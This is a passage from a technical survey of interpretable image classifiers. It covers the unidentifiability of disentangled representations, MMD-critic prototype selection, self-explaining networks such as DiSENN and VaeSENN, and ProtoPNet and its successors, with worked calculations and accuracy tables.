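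They assume that nature first draws d independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), and then produces an observation x, such as an image, from them. The learning method receives only the observations. The theorem states that if d is greater than 1, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- Every component of f(z) depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, except possibly on a set of probability zero.
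- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.

Two factors are enough to see why. Let slant z₁ and thickness z₂ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many digits by slant and thickness is therefore a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after a rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

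u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are again independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, but each mixes slant with thickness. If a digit's slant rises by 1, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71.

Two different processes could produce the same images. One samples slant and thickness and makes the image from them. The other samples u₁ and u₂, rotates them back into slant and thickness, and then makes the image in the same way. Both produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so it is impossible to determine from the images which process made them. Yet a method that recovers slant and thickness is right under the first process and wrong under the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an infinite amount of data would not help.

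The theorem doesn't require normally distributed factors, though they make it easier to picture. If the factors are uniformly distributed, one can convert each to a normal distribution, rotate them together, and convert the results back to uniform distributions.

The theorem applies only to methods that have to work for any data, and real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model needs built-in preferences, known as inductive biases, to settle on particular solutions, and that the data needs them too, so that those solutions are the true ones. The theorem also does not cover methods that use information beyond the images, such as labels for the factors, groups of images that share a factor, or the order of frames in a video.

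SENN has some of this information because it trains on class labels. But the label "7" does not specify slant or thickness, and every class score stayed the same in the sum-and-difference example. So labels alone do not determine which concepts a SENN learns.

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods were good enough in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. For each method they tried six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed, so a model with a bad setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier seed.

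Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. When they chose the settings that had scored best in one run, a new model with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% on a different dataset and measure. So anyone who trains a network on unlabelled concepts has to expect some runs to produce clearer concepts than others, and has to look at them to find out which. They did not test whether people find disentangled features easier to understand, although they name interpretability as a promising place to look for benefits.

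According to *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021), much of the field then turned to weak supervision, which gives a network partial hints instead of full labels. The paper's own network trains on pairs of images marked with a property they share, such as colour. It swaps the two images' colour codes and must still reconstruct both images, so the colour code has to hold what they have in common. The network compares each property's code with a short list of learned prototype vectors, and various shades of blue can end up at the same prototype. A decoder then draws the prototypes for a user to check. The method avoids the problem of the two worlds, but somebody has to know in advance which properties matter and which images share them. Stammer and colleagues built a dataset of coloured geometric shapes for the purpose, with 5,000 training pairs.

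### Choosing a set of examples

A perfectly disentangled concept would still need good examples. Picking each example separately by its activation can produce several near-copies of the same image. Judging whole sets is better, but there are quickly too many to check them all. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 images out of 100, and more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 9 out of 6,000.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, had already proposed a method for this problem, called MMD-critic. The name comes from maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The method looks for a small set of examples whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all the data. It needs a similarity function k(x, y), called a kernel, such as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and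 approaches 0 as they move apart. For n data points and a set S of |S| prototypes, the score to maximise is

J(S) = (2 / (n|S|)) Σ_i Σ_{j∈S} k(x_i, x_j) − (1 / |S|²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(x_i, x_j)

The first term is large if the prototypes resemble many data points. The second subtracts the average similarity among the prototypes, so near-duplicate prototypes lower the score.

MMD-critic builds its set of prototypes greedily. It starts with none, tries every data point, adds the one that gives the highest score, and repeats until it has enough.

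The "diagonal stroke" concept from the invented SENN example shows the difference from choosing the images with the top activations. Suppose six images activate the concept strongly: four 7s (0.97, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.86) and two slanted 1s (0.90 and 0.87). Suppose also that the similarity is 0.8 between two images of the same digit and 0 between a 7 and a 1. The two images with the highest activations are both 7s, so from those two images alone a viewer can't tell whether the concept is the diagonal stroke or the flat bar.

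MMD-critic starts by scoring single images. A 7 has a total similarity of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 to the six images, including itself, so it scores (2/6) × 3.4 − 1 = 0.13. A 1 scores (2/6) × 1.8 − 1 = −0.40. The method therefore takes a 7 first. The possible pairs then score as follows:

| Set | Resemblance to the data | Similarity within the set | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 7s | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A 7 and a 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

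It adds a 1, which shares the 7's diagonal stroke but not its flat bar, so the pair makes the concept's meaning clearer.

The activations only determined which six images were in the pool, and MMD-critic did not use them to choose prototypes from it. If the pool had been all of MNIST, the prototypes would have represented handwritten digits in general and revealed nothing about the concept. The result also depends on the kernel. If the kernel measures similarity in a network's latent space, the prototypes are representative in that space but may not seem representative to a person.

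Greedy selection found the best pair in this example. A classic theorem guarantees that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score meets three conditions. The score must be 0 for the empty set, never fall when the set grows, and be submodular, which means that adding an example to a set raises the score by no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it.

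These conditions are demanding. In slides on the paper *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) lists the kernel requirements from which Kim and colleagues derive their guarantee. One requires the similarity between any two different data points to be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a point's similarity to itself. For the six digits, the limit is 1/273, far below the 0.8 in the example. For 1,000 images, it is about one-billionth. A kernel that meets this limit treats all images as almost equally unrelated, so all sets of the same size get nearly the same score, and the guarantee does little to help choose between them.

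*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) removed the requirement by giving each prototype its own non-negative weight, which also shows how much of the data the prototype represents. The score is no longer submodular, but it is close enough for a weaker guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, where γ is now a positive number measuring how close the score is to submodular.

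Kim and colleagues also argued that prototypes are rarely enough by themselves, so their method adds "criticisms", which are examples the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it compares each data point's average similarity to all the data with its average similarity to the prototypes, and picks varied points where the two differ most. For one dog breed in ImageNet, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

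In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked people to assign a new animal photograph to one of six groups. The participants saw each group in one of four ways:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The study had only four participants and their results varied widely, so the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. The larger gap between chosen and random images is more encouraging, but it also needs to be confirmed in a bigger study.

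SENN did not use this kind of selection, but later work has combined it with learned concepts. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a post hoc method that finds concepts in an image classifier with a variational autoencoder, then uses MMD-critic to pick prototypes for those concepts from the training images.

### DiSENN and VaeSENN

The variational autoencoder (VAE) was also the basis of two attempts to repair SENN. While an ordinary autoencoder maps an image to one point in latent space, a VAE maps it to a distribution with a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each concept i. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the image from a random sample of this distribution, so neighbouring points must produce similar images. This removes many of the gaps in latent space where an ordinary decoder would produce meaningless images.

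Training also penalises the difference between each cloud and a standard normal distribution. The version known as a β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, usually above 1, and minimises

reconstruction error + β Σ_i ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

A concept with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty but carries no information. A concept with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for an image places that image precisely and adds 3.8β. Training therefore favours precision only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Because the dimensions of the standard normal target are independent, a higher β should also push the concepts towards independence.

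The students who had rebuilt SENN replaced its autoencoder with a β-VAE and called the result DiSENN, for disentangled SENN. They also changed the prototypes. To explain concept i for an image, DiSENN takes the following steps:

1. The encoder computes the means μ_1 to μ_k of the image's concepts.
2. The network replaces μ_i with a series of evenly spaced values between μ_i − q and μ_i + q, where q depends on the usual range of the concept. All the other means stay fixed.
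3. The decoder draws an image for each value.

The images form a row in which only one concept changes. In one of omarelb's examples, the first row shows a digit changing in width and the second shows it changing in angle. Such a row covers much more of the concept's range than a grid of top examples, and readers don't have to guess what a set of unrelated images has in common. But the decoder generates the images, so the row has the same weaknesses as the decoded prototypes of Li and colleagues.

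Other rows were harder to name. In one row of DiSENN's explanation of a 7, a round blob opens at the left corner, becomes a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. The concept counted for 7 and against 5, which is sensible, but these changes hardly amount to a single property. Two concepts in the same explanation also overlapped. The students considered DiSENN an improvement, based on their own reading of such rows, and concluded that further progress would depend on research into disentanglement.

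A second project, described in the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, tried to keep irrelevant detail out of the concepts. Its network, VaeSENN, has two β-VAEs. The first decoder receives the digit's class label as well as the code, so the code doesn't have to store the class and can describe the handwriting style. The second decoder receives this style code, so the second code, which holds the concepts, doesn't have to store the style. The network uses only the concepts in its prediction.

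VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its latent space was smoother. When the project team added random noise to the concepts of ten test images and decoded them, VaeSENN's pictures degraded visibly less than SENN's. The team also produced rows of 4s by varying one style dimension from −2 to 2 with the others at 0. Two rows seemed to show rotation, and another showed the horizontal line moving from high to low. These rows are easy to interpret, but they depict styles, which VaeSENN deliberately excludes from its predictions. If the style code held everything except the class, the concepts would need to store only which digit the image shows. A concept that means "this is a 4" does little to explain why the network answered 4.

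A smooth decoder does not make the encoder stable either. A follow-up post, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, accepts the criticism by Zheng and colleagues that a slightly altered 4 should not receive the concepts of a 5, and proposes another extension of the design to prevent this.

VaeSENN showed no clear gain in concept diversity. The rotation example helps explain why a β-VAE could leave concepts overlapping. The target of its penalty is a standard normal distribution, the round cloud in the example. Concepts that mix slant with thickness can match that distribution as well as concepts that separate the two. VaeSENN's class labels help separate style from class, but they don't help separate the concepts from one another.

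## Prototypes as parts of training images, 2019

DiSENN and VaeSENN used a decoder to show people their concepts, but an earlier network by Chen and colleagues, ProtoPNet, did not need one. ProtoPNet appeared online in 2018 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. It changed the digit network of Li and colleagues in two ways. Each prototype represents a small part of an image instead of a whole one, and the network projects each prototype onto a patch of a training photograph, which shows people what the prototype is. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe ProtoPNet as the first neural architecture based on prototypical parts, and they found 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite it.

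### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet classifies a bird photograph in five steps:

1. The backbone and the added layers produce the 7-by-7 grid, in which each of the 49 cells, or patches, has a feature vector z. A sigmoid function keeps every number in z between 0 and 1.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² between every patch and every prototype p. Ten prototypes for each of 200 species make 2,000 prototypes and 98,000 distances.
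3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The score of species k is v_k = Σ_j w_kj s_j, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Because of the logarithm, close matches count most. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores only 0.10. A prototype far from every patch therefore contributes almost nothing. The digit network classified largely by elimination, but in ProtoPNet a species gets a high score mainly because parts of the photograph closely match its prototypes.

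Since only the highest score counts, a wing prototype can match a wing anywhere in the photograph. The arrangement of the matches also doesn't affect the prediction, so a head below a wing would count as much as a head above it. The 49 scores still form a map of where the prototype matches best, which the network enlarges to the size of the photograph and shows as a heat map.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. The best match for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, and the best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. Ignoring ε, one can recover the squared distance from a score with d² = 1/(eˢ − 1), which gives 0.020 and 0.308. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If these were the only two prototypes, the class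 scores would be:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Contribution to clay-coloured sparrow | Contribution to Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 0.020 | 3.954 | 3.95 | −1.98 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | 0.308 | 1.447 | −0.72 | 1.45 |
| Total | | | 3.23 | −0.53 |

With only these two species to choose from, softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%.

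### What the loss does to the latent space

The training loss has three terms:

L = CrsEnt + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the same classification error as in the digit network. It depends only on the differences between class scores, so it can be low even if no patch is close to any prototype. The other two terms control the distances. Let d²(i, j) be the squared distance from prototype j to the nearest patch of training image i. Then, for n training images:

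- Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min d²(i, j), where the minimum is over the prototypes of the image's own class
- Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min d²(i, j), where the minimum is over the prototypes of all other classes

The cluster term, Clst, pulls at least one patch of every image towards at least one prototype of the correct species. It resembles R₂ in the digit network, but it uses the class labels and needs only one matching patch. It does not constrain the other 48 patches, which may show branches or sky.

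The separation term, Sep, was new. It has a minus sign, so training lowers it by pushing the patches of each image away from the prototypes of other species. If the sparrow photograph were a training image, it would add 0.020 to the sum in Clst and −0.308 to the sum in Sep.

Suppose a clay-coloured sparrow prototype represented a streaky brown back. Many other sparrows also have streaky brown backs, so their photographs would contain patches close to the prototype and Sep would be high. The weights of −0.5 have a similar effect, because a strong match with another species' prototype lowers the score of the correct species. Training therefore favours features that distinguish one species from the rest, but it discourages prototypes for features that several species share, which a birdwatcher might well use.

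Training needs only the species label of each photograph, which saves a great deal of labelling work. But the loss has no term for body parts such as heads or wings, so it doesn't require all the patches near a prototype to show the same part. Chen and colleagues hoped for a "semantically meaningful" latent space and judged the result by visual inspection.

### Three training stages

Training alternates between three stages:

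1. **Features and prototypes.** Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to reduce L, while the last layer's weights stay fixed.
2. **Projection.** The network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class. If a species has 30 training photographs, there are 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidates.
3. **Last layer.** With everything else fixed, the network adjusts the weights w_kj to minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty, λ Σ |w_kj|, on the weights between prototypes and other classes. This problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima in which training could get stuck.

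The penalty in the third stage pushes the negative weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another". If the weights reach 0 in the sparrow example, the class scores are 3.954 and 1.447. The clay-coloured sparrow's lead shrinks from 3.76 to 2.51, but its score now depends only on its own prototype.

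After projection, a prototype is identical to a training patch only until the features change again. According to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the design to recordings of brain activity, the original network projected its prototypes at epochs 10, 20 and 30, and the prototypes moved freely in between. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) report in *This Looks Better than That* that early projections may lower accuracy, but that the effect stabilises as training continues. The third stage changes neither features nor prototypes, so if training finishes with it, the prototypes still match training patches exactly. However, several prototypes can end up on the same patch, making them duplicates.

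To display a prototype, the network computes the heat map for its source photograph, which is a 7-by-7 map of match strength enlarged to the size of the photograph, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. In a 224-by-224 photograph, that is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle covers at least the area of a 50-by-50 square.

### The projection theorem

Moving a prototype changes its similarity scores, so projection could change a prediction. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the change for images that the network classified correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before projection, a its position afterwards, and z the image's nearest patch to b. The theorem has four assumptions:

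- The same patch z is still the nearest one after projection.
- The prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the image. For some δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ). Every prototype of another class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
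- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

Under these assumptions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most Δ. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

Suppose the two sparrow scores came from just before a projection, with one prototype per class and δ = 0.5. The clay-coloured sparrow's head is √0.020 ≈ 0.14 from its patch, so the prototype may move by at most 0.031. The Brewer's sparrow's head is 0.55 from its patch and may move by at most about 0.10. Δ is log 2.25 ≈ 0.81. The lead of 2.51 is larger than 2Δ = 1.62, so the projection will not change the prediction if both prototypes stay within these limits.

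The guarantee is much weaker for the real network. With ten prototypes per class, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of δ, so the correct class's logit must exceed the runner-up's by at least 13.9. This makes the correct class about a million times as probable as the runner-up, a much stricter condition than Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe such predictions as made "with some confidence".

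The bound is loose, which is part of the problem. Δ stays above 6.9 even if the prototypes, and therefore the scores, hardly change. Under the second assumption, the squared distance to a correct-class prototype grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ, which lowers its similarity score by at most log(1+δ). In the example, this limit is 0.41, compared with 0.81 in the theorem. Projection may therefore do much less damage than the theorem allows for.

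The assumptions are also hard to meet. All ten prototypes of the correct species must be within a distance of 1 of some patch, even if one of them represents a wing that is hidden in the photograph. The cluster term pulls only one of the ten close. The weights for other classes must also be 0, but they are still −0.5 at the first projection.

The theorem gives conditions under which replacing learned vectors with real patches leaves predictions unchanged. It involves only latent-space distances and class scores, so it does not guarantee that a person will understand what those patches have in common with a new photograph. A prototype could move onto a patch of sky without changing any prediction. Elhadri and colleagues found less theoretical analysis in recent work on part-prototypes than in this early paper.

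### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones without a prototype layer, training both on the same cropped bird photographs. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Backbone | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
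| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototype layer raised accuracy for the two oldest backbones, the VGG networks, and lowered it for the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best ordinary networks of the time. The combined score is still a sum of weighted similarities, but a reader now has 30 prototypes per species to consider. This comparison favors ProtoPNet because it sets three combined networks against single ones.

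Cropping made the task easier. On whole photographs, ProtoPNets with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 backbones scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, and the three combined scored 80.8%. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports a later test in which a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes averaged 70.2% over four runs.

The second dataset, Stanford Cars, contains photographs of 196 car models. Accuracy with and without prototypes differed by at most 3 percentage points. Three combined ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, while the best ordinary network in the comparison reached 92.8%.

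Some of the lost accuracy came from the way ProtoPNet measures similarity. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the paper's appendix (2026), where both versions received the same kind of tuning, accuracy on uncropped bird images rose from 69.2% to 78.6% with DenseNet-161, from 84.5% to 86.5% with ResNet-50 and from 69.2% to 73.4% with VGG-19. The ResNet-50 was trained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, which helps explain its higher scores.

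Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the squared distance gave most of the same gain with DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50, but none with VGG-19. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures rank matches identically. ProtoPNet's original distance therefore made it less accurate than a part-prototype network can be.

By 2026, a network could use prototypes with very little loss of accuracy. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) added them to a more modern backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, without retraining it. With prototypes, the network scored 87.6% on birds and 92.6% on cars; without them, it scored 88.4% and 92.4%. Comparing car results from different years requires some caution, because the original dataset is no longer available and the copy that Moffett and colleagues used instead has known labelling errors.

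### The case for explanations used in the prediction

Chen and colleagues argued that ProtoPNet's explanation takes part in the classification. Deleting a prototype from the explanation would also mean deleting its term from the class score. They did not claim that ProtoPNet was the most accurate bird classifier.

"This Looks Like That" also compares ProtoPNet with attention-based networks, which highlight the regions of an image that they use. Such a network can mark a woodpecker's head, but it doesn't show what the head resembles. In some of these networks, a second network chooses the regions, and its choices are not explained. One could search the training photographs for patches that activate the same features and call them prototypes, but the network would not have used them in its prediction. ProtoPNet highlights a region because it is similar to a stored patch, and it can show both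 the region and the patch.

Willard and colleagues make the same case more concretely, arguing that a person can audit each step of the prediction, which consists of a visible comparison followed by a multiplication and a sum. The multiplication and the sum are easy to check, but the comparison is not.

To show that the network's matches also make sense to people, Chen and colleagues looked up the patches nearest to several prototypes. One prototype's nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They reported that a prototype's nearest patches generally showed the same thing. Some prototypes had nearest patches from a mixture of species. These prototypes usually represented background, and the network could remove them automatically. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the patches agreed,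 arguing that the existing dataset for such measurements might lack the concepts that matter for birds.

Later measurements were less favourable. Janusz and colleagues list an average purity of 0.46 out of 1 for ProtoPNet on test photographs of birds. Purity is the share of a prototype's matching patches that show the same labelled body part.

The boxes around the patches may mislead people as well. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the prototypes of ProtoPNet and its successors usually correspond to the full image rather than a part of the object. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a network that avoids this by encoding each part separately, so the rest of the image cannot affect a match.

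## How many prototypes, and how to keep them different, 2021 to 2026

ProtoPNet has 2,000 bird prototypes, far more than anyone can inspect, and many of them repeat each other. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a bird for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes represent nearly the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten represent background. Researchers use the term prototype collapse for cases where several prototypes of one class end up representing the same evidence.

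Prototypes also repeat each other across species. ProtoPNet gives every species its own set, so if several warblers have yellow feathers, each needs its own "yellow feathers" prototype. Sharing prototypes between species reduces this repetition, but it doesn't stop the prototypes of one species from collapsing into near-copies of each other.

### Why training produces copies

ProtoPNet's classification loss falls as the correct species' lead grows, regardless of which prototypes produce it. Suppose a wing stripe puts a warbler 3 points ahead of the most similar species, and its throat puts it 1 point ahead. One prototype for each part gives the warbler a lead of 4 points and a probability of 98.2%. Two prototypes on the stripe give it a lead of 6 points and a probability of 99.8%. The second stripe prototype adds no information, but it lowers the loss more than a throat prototype would. The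 throat prototype is more useful only in photographs that hide the wing. ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms don't correct this, because neither compares two prototypes of the same species.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the copies to neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to converge on their average late in training. If all the patches of a species had the same feature vector, all its prototypes would move towards that vector. This explanation extends to patches a finding that originally concerned the single feature vector a network computes for a whole image. It would also undermine any remedy that changes only the prototypes, because even very different prototypes could not pick out different parts of a photograph if all its patches had the same feature vector.

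### Merging, pooling and branching

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start with a trained ProtoPNet and merge similar prototypes. Distance in latent space is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because the separation term pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same thing. ProtoPShare compares their scores on the training images instead. If g(x, p) is the highest similarity between prototype p and any patch of image x, the similarity of prototypes p and q is

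d(p, q) = 1 / Σ_x (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

In each round, the method takes a small percentage of the most similar pairs, removes one prototype from each pair and transfers its weights to the other. It then retrains the last layer. One merged prototype replaced 18 prototypes from 17 species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings.

To test the measure, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one the most similar by this measure and the other the closest in latent space. The participants judged the first pair more consistent in 195 of 285 answers, chose the second in 61 and were undecided in 29. However, the measure does not account for where in the image the scores come from, so using it could merge a red-head prototype with a black-wing prototype if the two features always occur together.

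With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging prototypes down to 400 gave an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start.

ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, introduced a year later, shares prototypes from the start of training. It has a pool of 202 prototypes for the birds, and each species has ten slots to fill from the pool. Choosing a prototype for a slot is an all-or-nothing decision, which gradient descent cannot adjust gradually. ProtoPool therefore starts with a mixture of all the prototypes in each slot and slowly turns it into a choice. If q_i is the slot's learned preference for prototype i, the prototype's share of the slot is

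y_i = exp((q_i + η_i)/τ) / Σ_m exp((q_m + η_m)/τ)

The η terms are random noise, added so that different prototypes are tried in the slot, and τ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose a slot's scores for three prototypes are 2, 1 and 0. Without the noise, the prototypes' shares of the slot are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.2, the first prototype's share is over 99%.

An additional penalty discourages two slots of the same species from choosing the same prototype. Without it, accuracy on birds fell from 85.5% to 82.4%. Replacing the noisy, falling-temperature formula with an ordinary softmax reduced accuracy to 80.3%, and making both changes reduced it to 65.1%. But the penalty compares only the slots' choices, so if the pool contains two nearly identical wing prototypes, a species can use both without being penalized.

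ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage background prototypes. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the photograph from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches sky everywhere scores low. Forty participants rated how salient the highlighted features were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.66 with this change and 2.85 without it, and accuracy was almost the same.

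*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype. If the nearest patch in the photograph is at distance d from that prototype, the photograph goes right with probability exp(−d) and left with probability 1 − exp(−d). For example, distances of 0.1 and 2 at two successive branching points give probabilities of 0.90 for going right and then 0.86 for going left, so the photograph follows this path with probability 0.78. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by the path probabilities.

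The bird tree starts with 511 prototypes. After training, Nauta and colleagues remove branches whose leaves hardly favour any species, which leaves about 202 prototypes and barely changes accuracy. Following only the most likely path changes accuracy from 82.20% to 82.19%. A reader then has to check about eight prototypes per photograph, and at most nine.

A drawback of the short path is that some of its steps depend on a prototype being absent. ProtoTree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that an explanation could consist entirely of absent features. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings may be a sparrow, but the same description fits many other species. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear, probably because a single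 patch there has to divide many species into two groups.

The ProtoPool paper compares these networks with TesNet, a 2021 design by Wang, Liu and colleagues that keeps ten prototypes per class:

| Network | Backbone | Bird prototypes | Bird accuracy | Car prototypes | Car accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |
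| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 202 | 85.5% | 195 | 88.9% |

ProtoPool matches ProtoPNet's accuracy with about an eighth of the prototypes on birds and a tenth on cars. ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet on birds is less convincing, because its ResNet-50 was pretrained on nature photographs. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) reports 81.1% for ProtoPNet with the same kind of backbone, and Moffett and colleagues later reached 84.5%.

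Using fewer prototypes does not necessarily make them clearer. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency scores for the bird networks. These scores measure how regularly a prototype matches the same labelled body part in different photographs of its class. ProtoPNet scores 28.3, ProtoPool 35.7, ProtoTree 16.4 and ProtoPShare 9.9.

According to Elhadri and colleagues, sharing and pruning reduce duplicates but don't determine the best number of prototypes. A small set is easier to read, while a larger one lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the best number. ProtoPool's accuracy levelled off at around 200 prototypes.

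### Soft penalties and hard constraints

TesNet is designed to make the prototypes within each class differ. According to Donnelly and colleagues, it compares patches and prototypes by cosine similarity and adds a loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class toward being orthogonal, meaning that the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. Another loss term separates the latent spaces of different classes.

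A common penalty for keeping prototypes different is the sum of the squared entries of PPᵀ − I, where P is the matrix with the prototypes as its rows and I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, two prototypes of length 1 with an angle φ between them can be written as (1, 0) and (cos φ, sin φ). The diagonal entries of PPᵀ − I are then zero and the other two are both cos φ, so the penalty is 2cos²φ. It is 2 for identical prototypes, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

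Now suppose the most useful feature for classification points along (1, 0). Keep p₁ fixed there, and suppose that turning p₂ towards it lowers the classification loss by a·cos φ. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training minimises

0.2 cos²φ − a cos φ

If a = 0.2, the minimum is at cos φ = 0.5, so the prototypes end up 60 degrees apart. If a is 0.4 or more, the minimum is at cos φ = 1, and p₂ becomes a copy of p₁ despite the penalty. The penalty is a soft constraint because training can increase it when doing so lowers the classification loss by a larger amount.

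A hard constraint allows only orthogonal prototypes. Suppose a training step moves p₂ from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.87). The method removes the part of p₂ that points along p₁, which leaves (0, 0.87). It then rescales the result to length 1, which returns p₂ to (0, 1), however large a is. In more dimensions, p₂ could still turn towards other features while staying orthogonal to p₁.

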